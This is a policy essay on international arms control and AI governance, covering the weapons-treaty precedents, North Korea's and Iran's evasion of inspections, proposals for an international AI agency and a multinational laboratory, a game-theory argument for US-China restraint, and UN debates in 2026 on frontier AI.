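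Twenty-five years later the convention has 189 members and still no inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. A working group set up in 2022 is discussing verification again, and it too works by consensus. President Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must now cover attacks on crops and equipment as well as risks from AI.

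### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets members add protocols on particular weapons. Members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they set up a formal group of experts in 2016. The group could recommend only what every government would accept.

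Most governments wanted to go faster. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to start negotiations, while five voted against and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The five were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Three weeks later the convention's 128 members met in Geneva, where a majority could not force a decision.

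On 21 November the members compromised by giving the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and putting off the decision on whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had led the demand for a binding protocol. They and many others think the laws of war did not anticipate machines that choose targets.

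The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). Both views are defensible, because the experts now have to write actual rules, but the United States and Russia can still block the result in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary. The convention's members last adopted a protocol in 2003.

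Russia's argument is partly right, since an army that uses a robot to attack civilians already breaks the law. But a safety standard would also have to specify how reliably a weapon must tell a soldier from a farmer and who has to test it, which existing law does not do.

### Voting, or going ahead without the objectors

Consensus becomes much harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is about 82% with ten members (0.98^10) and about 8% with 128 (0.98^128). Real governments influence one another, and a few object much more often than the rest, but the example shows why even a popular proposal can fail.

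Governments have sometimes bypassed a veto by taking a treaty to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by majority vote. India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the assembly adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and the assembly adopted it within a week.

States can adopt a treaty by vote, but the vote can't make any state join it. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in 2014 without the United States or Russia. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after 30 years because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, nine of which have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Its monitoring stations already operate and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule can bind members that voted against a change,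 but the United States and Russia are unlikely to give other countries that much power over their weapons.

Smaller groups of states can also go ahead without the others. After the conventional weapons talks produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited any willing government to negotiate a complete ban. The treaty was ready for signature 14 months later. More than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. China, Russia and the United States stayed out. Since 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left, because they fear a Russian attack and Russia never gave up its own mines.

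An agreement without the main producers can still work if it addresses a problem within its members' borders, such as clearing mines from their fields. It works less well if the danger comes from countries outside the agreement. A frontier AI agreement without the United States and China would have this weakness. It could still set conditions for selling AI to its members, and it would already be in place if a serious accident persuaded the two governments to join.

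### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its accounts of nuclear material until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspicious sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. A member may withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and an explanation. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out.

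The United States then offered North Korea a reason to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, with inspectors present, in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

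On 10 January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, blaming American threats. It said it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served 89 of the required 90 days in 1993. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council the next month, but the council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the country's first nuclear test. China and Russia had not wanted to pressure a neighbour.

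### Iran's closed sites

Iran has restricted inspections without leaving the treaty. In 2015 it accepted unusually close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States left that deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

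Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency treats as significant. The agency has not been able to check the material since. Its only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

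In November 2026 the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

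Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would be blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reports.

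Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends inspections after an attack, and Iran had been reducing access for four years before it was first bombed. It does have good reason to fear another attack, since nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The IAEA now asks only for "incremental steps".

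Countries can reduce the fear that declared sites will become targets by promising not to attack each other's. India and Pakistan agreed to this in 1988 and have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, through several military crises. Countries competing in AI could do the same with large data centres, whose locations are hard to hide anyway. However, India and Pakistan have no right to inspect each other's sites under the agreement, so neither can check that the other's list is complete.

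### Making it expensive to leave

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a procedure to stop a Security Council veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one veto was enough to restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over the objections of Russia and China, but this did not persuade Iran to let inspectors return.

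Suppliers can write penalties into their contracts. American nuclear cooperation agreements generally let the United States demand its equipment and material back if the buyer breaks its safeguards agreement. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged all suppliers to secure the same right in case a buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and affirmed that countries that leave remain responsible for violations they committed as members. The right to reclaim equipment and material would have mattered little to North Korea, which had built its plutonium plants largely by itself, but would matter more to a country that had bought its whole industry abroad.

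Many countries are in that position with AI. A member that left an AI agreement could lose its supply of new chips at once and its access to foreign models within hours. But its existing chips and any model weights it had downloaded would keep working. As with Trager's plan for certifying countries, the threat of losing access would be weakest against the United States and perhaps China. Barrett's trade-off also applies, because a government that expects to lose a lot by leaving may decide not to join.

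A longer notice period would be easier to agree on. If training a frontier model takes about three months, a government that gave three months' notice could begin a forbidden run that day and finish as its obligations ended. A year's notice, with inspectors on site throughout, would give the other members time to find out what the government was doing and try to dissuade it. This would not have stopped North Korea from evading inspection, because it expelled the inspectors before giving notice. An agreement could therefore treat expelling inspectors as a breach that immediately stops chip supplies, even if the state has not formally withdrawn.

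## Proposals for an international AI agency

An agreement like this would need a body to count the chips, notice when a country shut inspectors out, and tell suppliers to stop deliveries. No existing body does this for AI. Proposals for one range from a committee that writes reports to a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They differ most in what would happen to a company or country that broke the rules.

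### Seven kinds of institution

LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Older fields have examples of each:

- building scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does
- building political consensus and setting norms, as the G7 and G20 do
- coordinating policy and regulation, as ICAO does in aviation
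- enforcing standards or restrictions, as the IAEA helps to do through safeguards
- stabilising a system and responding to emergencies, as the WHO does in epidemics
- doing research jointly, as European countries do in particle physics at CERN
- distributing benefits or access, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does

International bodies already try to build scientific and political consensus on AI, and the network of AI safety institutes does a little coordination. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want enforcement, often with some sharing of benefits to persuade poorer countries to join.

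The LawAI review warns that calls for an international AI agency may underestimate how much diplomacy has changed since governments founded the older agencies. Governments now tend to extend an existing organisation or sign a nonbinding agreement instead of creating a new body. They could also apply existing international law to AI, or rely on one large market's rules spreading abroad. The review focuses on new institutions because they might cope better with a technology this unusual, but it doesn't claim they are easier to set up.

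### An agency modelled on the IAEA

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the more detailed designs. It describes four institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an International AI Agency to monitor it, a treaty on AI chips, and a joint laboratory for the United States and its allies.

National regulators would handle most of the enforcement. A company would have to tell its government before it trained a model using more than about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. Later it might have to submit a written case that the training was acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear plant does, and eventually wait for approval. Regulators could also block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

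Auditors could look for undeclared training by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

The International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and check that they worked. Belfield wants it to grow out of the network of AI safety institutes in stages: testing models together, agreeing on safeguards at AI summits, monitoring whether countries follow them, and finally trying out inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology. The institutes have since carried out joint tests, but they narrowed their mandate to measurement in 2025, which moved them away from monitoring.

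The chip treaty would penalize countries without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing advanced AI chips, as in the plan by Trager and colleagues. Each chip would have a unique identity in a register, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Security features inside the chips might later do some of this checking.

This penalty would be unusually easy to impose, because very few companies make what AI developers need. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. The governments of a few countries could therefore enforce the treaty just by refusing export licences.

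The design assumes that the best models will keep needing huge amounts of computing. Belfield expected that training a frontier model in 2030 could take up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A project of that size would be hard to hide. But Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing needed or if developers could spread training over many sites.

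### One laboratory for everybody

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that governments jointly run the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other advanced AI development, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The consortium would be highly secure, focus on safety and share the benefits among its members. The paper deliberately does not address whether governments could agree to this or what laws they would need to enforce the ban.

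A monopoly would make inspection simpler, because any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge whether a company had tested its model properly. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* likewise finds that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other restrictions, but might erode national sovereignty. It also notes that many scholars and policymakers preferred this solution early in the nuclear age.

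The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) resembles the Baruch Plan, which the United States put forward in 1946. Under that plan, a UN authority would have controlled uranium mines and owned or managed the plants that could make material for bombs. It would also have punished violators, and no country could have vetoed the punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. MAGIC would face the same dispute over timing, because the country with the best models would have to give up its lead before it could be sure that its rivals had stopped.

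Belfield proposes a smaller version, a joint laboratory. The United States, its allies and private companies would start with a pilot project, scale it up, absorb the remaining frontier projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The allies could start without China's consent, but China might reasonably see the laboratory as an alliance to defeat it, and speed up its own work in response.

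A less drastic plan would give more power to the bodies that already test models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that sets a computing threshold and requires audits of the largest models and of their developers' security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Each member would first have to pass a law giving its institute that power.

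The table compares these designs with the institution that a group of national leaders called for in September 2026.

| Step | Belfield's agency and chip treaty | MAGIC | Treaty run by safety institutes | The September call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Agency and members develop safeguards | Treaty bans advanced AI outside the consortium | Treaty sets a computing threshold | New institution sets standards |
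| Adopting it nationally | Each country regulates its own developers | Each member passes a ban | Each member requires audits | Governments coordinate their standards |
| Supervising | National regulators | The consortium runs its own laboratory, and members police everyone else | AI safety institutes | Left open |
| Checking | National audits, then international monitoring and trial inspections | Left to members | Audits of models, security and management | Independent evaluators, with an institution that can "enable verification" |
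| Penalising | National sanctions for companies, loss of chip imports for countries | Left to members | Institutes can pause development | None, but the institution can convene states |

### Would the United States and China both gain?

All of these designs would work much better if the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, joined. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, builds on that paper.

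Their claim contradicts the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It can still be right if the payoffs are different, for example if racing alone is less attractive than it looks because the winner may lose control of its own model. The table uses invented numbers and gives country A's result first and country B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
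|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore wants to do what the other does, and both would rather hold back together. The main obstacle is doubt that the other country will hold back, more than any temptation to race if it does.

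If *q* is the chance that B is holding back, A can expect 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Holding back is better when *q* is above 50%. An agency could therefore make holding back rational without punishing anyone, provided its inspections made each side more than 50% confident that the other was holding back.

The required confidence rises quickly if falling behind is dangerous. If A lost 4 units by holding back alone, it would need to be more than 83% sure that B would hold back too. The disagreement with the US government is over this point. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others will want near certainty, which current verification methods can't provide.

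### The law that already exists

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed because of company leaders' warnings about it. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. International lawyers could build on the duties that states already have to prevent some harms to one another.

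In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington state. It awarded compensation and set limits on the smelter's emissions. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on a case in which Albania had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters and 44 sailors had died. The court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

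A government whose hospitals were attacked by another country's AI agents could make a similar claim. It would have to show that the other government knew, or should have known, about the danger and failed to take reasonable care. Even voluntary international safety standards would help, because a court could use them to decide what reasonable care meant.

This route needs no new agency, but it usually works only after somebody has suffered harm. The ICJ can rule only if both governments have accepted its authority, and any compensation it awards can be hard to collect. Albania did not settle its debt to Britain until the 1990s.

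The UN General Assembly could get an answer sooner by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which takes a majority vote that no country can veto. It did this with climate change, and in July 2025 the court advised that states have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. Such opinions aren't binding, but lawyers cite them in national courts, which can impose penalties.

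### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has published several plans for governing AI, beginning with its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls China the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, and argues that AI needs one for the same reason nuclear technology needed the IAEA.

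The organisation now exists in Shanghai. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that it was the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. He described it as an open platform and invited more countries to join. The role he described sounds closer to coordination and development aid than to inspection.

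Fu also said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have more say. He wanted better regulation, emergency response and cooperation between countries, as well as a global framework with broad support. But he insisted that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides.

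That last point is hard to reconcile with Belfield's plan, which would build on American chip export controls. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. It proposes a framework centred on the UN instead. China might accept a rule that denied chips to any country that failed an inspection, but probably not while the United States denies it chips for other reasons.

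China's support for open models causes a different problem. At the Security Council, China called for more open-source cooperation, which would help countries that can't afford to train their own models but would also put the weights of powerful models beyond inspectors' control. An agency that China would join might therefore have to let developers publish most models but require tests before they publish the most dangerous ones.

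### What the UN has set up so far

When the General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025, it also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments, companies and researchers discuss what to do about AI. The dialogue opened in New York on 25 September 2025. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the meeting as part of a major UN effort that includes considering possible curbs on AI. The General Assembly planned further sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

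Neither body can impose requirements on companies or governments. Even so, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved it 117 to 2.

The LawAI review anticipated two difficulties for a panel like this. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments, and AI research has nothing comparable. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas AI researchers often need data that companies keep private, a problem the panel had with the Hugging Face breach. A treaty that gave the panel a right to incident data would greatly improve its work, even if it gave the panel no power to penalise.

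### The call of 21 September

On 21 September 2026, leaders convened by Norway and Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its 22 signatories came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, although the statement remained open to other leaders.

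The statement calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

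Most older agencies lack the last of these functions. An institution that met when a model reached, say, a certain skill at designing viruses would respond to what the model could do, while a threshold based on computing uses only a predictor of that ability. But someone would have to test the model and report the result quickly, and the developer might be the only one able to do so.

The wording is also cautious. "Explore" does not commit the signatories to act, and "enable" could mean approving test methods without sending any inspectors. The statement doesn't mention penalties. Such caution may have been necessary to get 20 countries to sign, since several have no frontier developer and others hope to attract one. Five of the countries, including Norway and Finland, later signed the Paris Declaration in November.

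### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The main opposition came from President Trump, who told the same assembly that his government would have no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

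On 23 September France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent". He wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to share reports, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI.

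Sam Altman of OpenAI, one of three company heads who also spoke, said that AI's most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for common ways to measure models and assess risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.

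Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying others of serious incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which was breached in July, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did.

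All four speakers wanted better incident reporting, so it is the most promising subject for a first agreement. Licensing would constrain the companies much more, since a regulator could refuse a licence. The three executives mostly asked for standards and information, which their companies could accept without giving anyone the power to stop them.

The permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about what should follow:

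| Country | Position at the council |
|---|---|
| United States | Rejected international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to press pause |
| China | Wanted the UN to be the main channel, with a larger voice for developing countries and no exclusive groups |
| Russia | Said each state should decide its own controls, and that talks should be between governments and based on consensus |
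| France | Wanted common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI |
| United Kingdom | Wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe, that AI companies were transparent and that countries were better prepared for accidents |

Xinhua's Chinese report and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) report these positions. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Russia's position is closer to the American one than its tone suggests, because either country can block an agreement in talks that require consensus. The Security Council could in principle order every UN member to regulate frontier AI, but any of its five permanent members could veto the order.

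Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the council should not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. Small countries have good reason to say so, since they would suffer from an accident but have no developer to regulate. Guterres leaves office as secretary-general at the end of December, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical. The secretary-general can't make rules for states but may bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council, and a serious AI incident could be such a threat.

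### A model trained outside the agreement

Suppose most countries have joined an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and a developer in a country that hasn't joined trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶. The training takes about 87 days on 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

The agency would probably learn about the chips before it learned about the model. The country files no declarations and admits no inspectors, but a register would show that member countries had exported the chips to it. Satellites could spot a data centre of this size, and employees might disclose it. None of this would prove that the chips were training one large model rather than thousands of small ones. The agency might learn that only when the developer announced its product or another country's intelligence service shared its findings.

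The agreement does not bind a country that never joined, so the agency could not fine the developer or order it to stop. The designs offer different substitutes:

| Who could act | What they could do | The main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-exporting countries, under Belfield's treaty | Stop selling advanced chips to the country | The developer keeps the chips it has |
| Members of MAGIC | Impose whatever sanctions they agree on | The plan leaves enforcement open |
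| Safety institutes with power to pause development | Pause any of the developer's work in member countries | They have no authority where the training takes place |
| States convened by the September call's institution | Negotiate with the country | There is no agreed penalty |
| A state that suffers harm | Bring a legal claim against the country | The country may refuse to go to court |
| The UN Security Council | Order sanctions that bind every UN member | One permanent member can veto them |

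*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban superintelligence altogether. Its members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to dissuade and prevent anyone from building it anywhere, on the grounds that a single success could be disastrous. But members might disagree about whether a cyberattack on a data centre was reasonable, and the UN Charter generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

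A ban on chip sales would delay the developer's next model but would not affect the one it had just trained. If the next model needed ten times as much computing, training it on the same 100,000 chips would take about 870 days. Better methods would shorten the delay. If they cut the computing needed by two-thirds after a year, a developer that started then would need about another 290 days. The ban would give the members perhaps a year or two to persuade the country to join.

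The result also depends on which country stays outside the agency. A small country that imports all its chips might join quickly to keep its supply. If the United States stayed outside, its companies would still design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it could veto any Security Council order. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have some power over the United States because they supply chipmaking machines, chips and memory that its companies need, but they also depend on American protection. Enforcement would then come mostly from American law and other countries' control over their own markets, as it does now.

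The Security Council has occasionally made rules for every country. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to supervise large AI training runs on its territory, even if it had not joined an international AI agency. The five permanent members supported the 2004 resolution because they all feared terrorists. To support one on AI, they would have to fear uncontrolled AI developers as much, including those in their own countries.

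### Would an agency slow useful AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the point that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. For a country that is ahead, restraint could mean giving up its advantage in return for promises it can't check. Restraint could also delay new medicines and other benefits for everyone.

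Belfield replies that a computing threshold affects only a handful of companies that each train a frontier model once or twice a year, and that complying would cost a small fraction of what they spend on development. A common test could save time if 20 governments accepted one result instead of each asking for its own. But this argument holds only if the threshold rises as models grow. If it stayed fixed at 10²⁶ operations, the rules would eventually cover ordinary companies too.

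The objection is therefore much stronger against MAGIC, which would stop every private frontier project, than against an agency that required tests. A moratorium makes sense only if the danger is very large. Years of delay could be reasonable to someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of the next generation of models, but not to someone who puts the chance at one in a million.

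### Who would control the agency?

MAGIC would put the most powerful AI in one laboratory. A government that dominated the consortium could use that AI against its rivals or its own citizens, and a thief would need to break into only one site. Delangue warned the Security Council about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and a single laboratory would make that asymmetry as large as possible.

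Supporters of a consortium can answer that competition is also concentrating power, in companies that voters don't control, and that a joint board would at least include several governments. This is a fair point about today's industry, but the members would still have to decide who could switch the system on, and a voting rule acceptable to both the United States and China would probably give each a veto.

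An agency that only inspects carries less of this danger because it would not own any models, but it would still hold valuable secrets about every developer. It could limit what its inspectors see, as the rules for chemical inspectors do. Rich and poor countries could share control of its budget, as they do in the Montreal Protocol's fund.

### Is the IAEA the wrong example?

Chips and model weights are harder to inspect than plutonium, and governments want AI for almost everything. War on the Rocks, drawing on work by Vaynman and Volpe, explains that arms control is more difficult when inspectors can't easily tell a weapon from a civilian product and when the technology is deeply integrated into ordinary industry. Biology has both problems. Large computing clusters are harder to inspect than nuclear plants but easier than biological facilities such as breweries, since inspectors can count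 thousands of chips in a building, though they can't tell from outside what the chips are for.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* raises a more serious doubt, because it finds no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Countries gave up chemical weapons partly because they had other ways to win wars, but armies might have no substitute for advanced AI.

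Those who reply mostly concede that the analogy is partial. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical agreements and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that governments have done similar things before, but warns against treating a ban on superintelligence as normal. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) also argues from earlier global risks, including infectious diseases. Üzümcü ran the OPCW while Syria's declared chemical weapons were being destroyed, so he has seen what inspectors can achieve and what they can overlook.

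The IAEA is also a poor model for setting up an agency quickly. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953 and it opened in 1957, but it had no standard agreement covering all of a country's nuclear material until the early 1970s. An AI agency that took as long would start inspecting in the 2040s. Expanding the network of safety institutes would be faster, though its members would first have to reverse their decision to concentrate on measurement.

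### Waiting for a disaster

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Nuclear history supports this, since states accepted a duty to report accidents after Chernobyl and wider inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. The Hugging Face breach brought AI executives to the Security Council but did not change the American position.

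Governments can still prepare an agreement on AI incidents. The Chernobyl convention took only five months, partly because negotiators could adapt guidelines on reporting cross-border releases that the IAEA had published in 1985. The countries that signed the September call could likewise test the definitions, forms and contact points for an AI agreement before it is negotiated. Preparing early would also lower the risk of a bad agreement, because governments in a crisis tend to use whatever powers they have, as the United States did when it shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models in June.
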